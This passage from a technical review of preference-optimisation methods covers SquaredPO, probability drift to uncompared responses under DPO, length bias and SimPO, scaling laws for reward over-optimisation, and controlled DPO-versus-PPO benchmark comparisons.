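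SquaredPO is a proposed loss that divides each log-ratio by the probability ratio. If t is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward is β(log t)/t instead of β log t. The loss penalises a chosen response more and more heavily as it becomes less likely, and only 4.21 per cent of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept becoming less likely. The table gives win rates against the original model, with GPT-4 as judge. χPO is an earlier method that also changes the penalty.

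| Epochs | DPO (%) | χPO (%) | SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

All three methods used the same offline data and the same whole-response labels, so the difference comes from the loss. SquaredPO prevents the damage but hardly improves on the original model. One reason may be that β(log t)/t is never greater than β/e, so making a chosen response more likely soon stops widening the margin. With β set to 0.01, as in these runs, SquaredPO can widen the margin substantially only by making rejected responses less likely.

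Other work reports the same imbalance. In *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, DPO ended with an implicit reward of about +2 for chosen responses and −25 for rejected ones. The chosen reward had fallen from an earlier peak but was still positive, so the chosen responses remained more likely than under the reference policy. Nearly all of the margin between the two rewards came from making the rejected responses less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, probability became concentrated on outputs that were already likely, while unlikely outputs lost a disproportionate amount.

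### Responses that nobody compared

As the two-token language showed, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of responses missing from the data. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and labellers compare only the first two.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
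| First policy | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.06 |
| Second policy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1.90 |

Both trained policies make the first response 2.5 times as likely as the second, so they have the same DPO loss. But the second policy nearly always generates a response that no one has judged.

An online learner would get feedback on the third response, because almost all its samples from the second policy would be that response. Each sample would incur a KL penalty of β log(0.93/0.1), or 0.22 if β is 0.1, and the reward model would score it. RLHF would settle on the second policy only if the reward model scored the third response 0.45 points higher than the first. This protection is limited, because a reward model that was not trained on such responses could easily be wrong by half a point.

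Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy RLHF can reach by fitting a reward and optimising it perfectly also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Their example has three responses, and the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero. If the data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second, DPO can reach its minimum while giving the third response a probability of 0.9, whereas RLHF always gives it zero.

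This case is extreme, because a real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero. The theorem also doesn't predict which minimum DPO will find. If the model in the table had a separate logit for each response, gradient descent to the same margin would give probabilities of about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, close to those of the first policy. In a real network, the responses share parameters, so changing the probabilities of two responses can change that of a third. Xu and colleagues tested small networks with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probabilities low.

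Song and colleagues criticise earlier counterexamples for assuming that labellers never make mistakes and that the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong. They assume instead that it is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of ε. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most of order

C · √ε

where C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference. A policy could always write the same response, so C is one divided by the smallest reference probability. In the table that is 10, but for a long response it is astronomically large. If the reference policy gives some response no probability at all, Song and colleagues show that DPO has no guarantee, however small ε is.

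The guarantee for RLHF has the same form, but C covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, that limit is 2R/β. The theorem requires coverage of all of these policies, although Raheja and Pochhi summarise the requirement as coverage of the optimal policy alone. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough. The limit can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, which would easily include the second policy in the table.

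HyPO tests the explanation directly. It keeps the DPO loss and the offline labels but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or reward model.

| Model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries | Win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries | KL from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | Win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
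| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | KL from the reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 28.4 | 30.7 |

Since the preference loss and labels were identical, the improvement comes from applying the penalty to the policy's own output. On the summaries, HyPO still did worse than PPO did in published results. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, which would explain the remaining gap.

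### Length

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up in long responses. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, a response of 100 tokens loses 10 and one of 300 tokens loses 30. If the shorter response is the chosen one and the longer is the rejected one, as in the example at the start of this section, this reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.127 without the model learning to tell good tokens from bad ones. Razin and colleagues noticed that the pairs with the highest CHES scores, which cause the most displacement, often had longer rejected responses.

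Response length is the difference in behaviour most closely connected with tokens. DPO's implicit reward has to be a sum of terms, one for each token, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs one number whatever the length of the response. The ordinary model may still learn to favour long answers if labellers do.

SimPO avoids the sum by averaging. Its loss, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, is

−E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

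where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1 lowers both averages equally and leaves this loss unchanged. However, without a reference policy, the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective.

### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

A policy can score better and better on a learned reward while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against that one, and tracked the gold score. In reinforcement learning, the gold score R follows the curve

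R = d · (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b are constants. The gold score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a third whole-response loss) with seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, win rates typically rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

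The curve from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the fit doesn't show that both kinds of training fail for the same reason.

The causes may well differ. PPO samples responses and reinforces those that the reward model scores highly, so it finds responses that the model overrates. Developers can detect this by having people or a stronger model check the high-scoring answers. DPO doesn't search for high-scoring responses during training, but many policies achieve the same loss, and some of them put their probability on responses outside the data. In a small artificial problem with three choices at each step and a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

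A decline in win rate is also harder to spot with DPO. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and either the DPO loss or the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs. The likelihood of chosen responses is not a reliable guide either, because win rates at first improved as it fell and declined only after it had fallen further.

Adding a length penalty to DPO changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but they still peaked and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward best for the smallest model and for models that had stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features such as length.

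### DPO and PPO on benchmarks

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. They attribute PPO's success partly to large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. Their best-known result is on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4 per cent of them when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts at each. They compare this with 16.4 per cent for AlphaCode, a different model with 41 billion parameters, so the six-point gap doesn't measure PPO's advantage over DPO.

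*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods in a more controlled way. Both started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and the same preference data was used for DPO and for PPO's reward model. Before preference training, the model's average score across six categories of ability, based on 11 benchmarks, was 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
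|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO models were also much more likely than DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

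The data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one that was much better at picking the best of several answers. PPO's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53 to 58 per cent, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

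None of these tests isolates the unit of action, because PPO also differs from DPO in its samples, reward model and critic. The 2025 comparison of online and offline DPO by Swamy and colleagues comes closer. Online training leads by 10 to 12 points in that comparison, much more than PPO does in the table, though a win rate on summaries and an average over benchmarks are not on the same scale. Shi and colleagues found that online DPO with true labels can beat RLHF if the reward model is weak.

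Developers of open models have used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, and online reinforcement learning for Qwen3 (with GSPO) and GLM-5.2 (with SAO). The two online methods differ in their unit of action, since GSPO treats the response as a whole and SAO relies on a critic.
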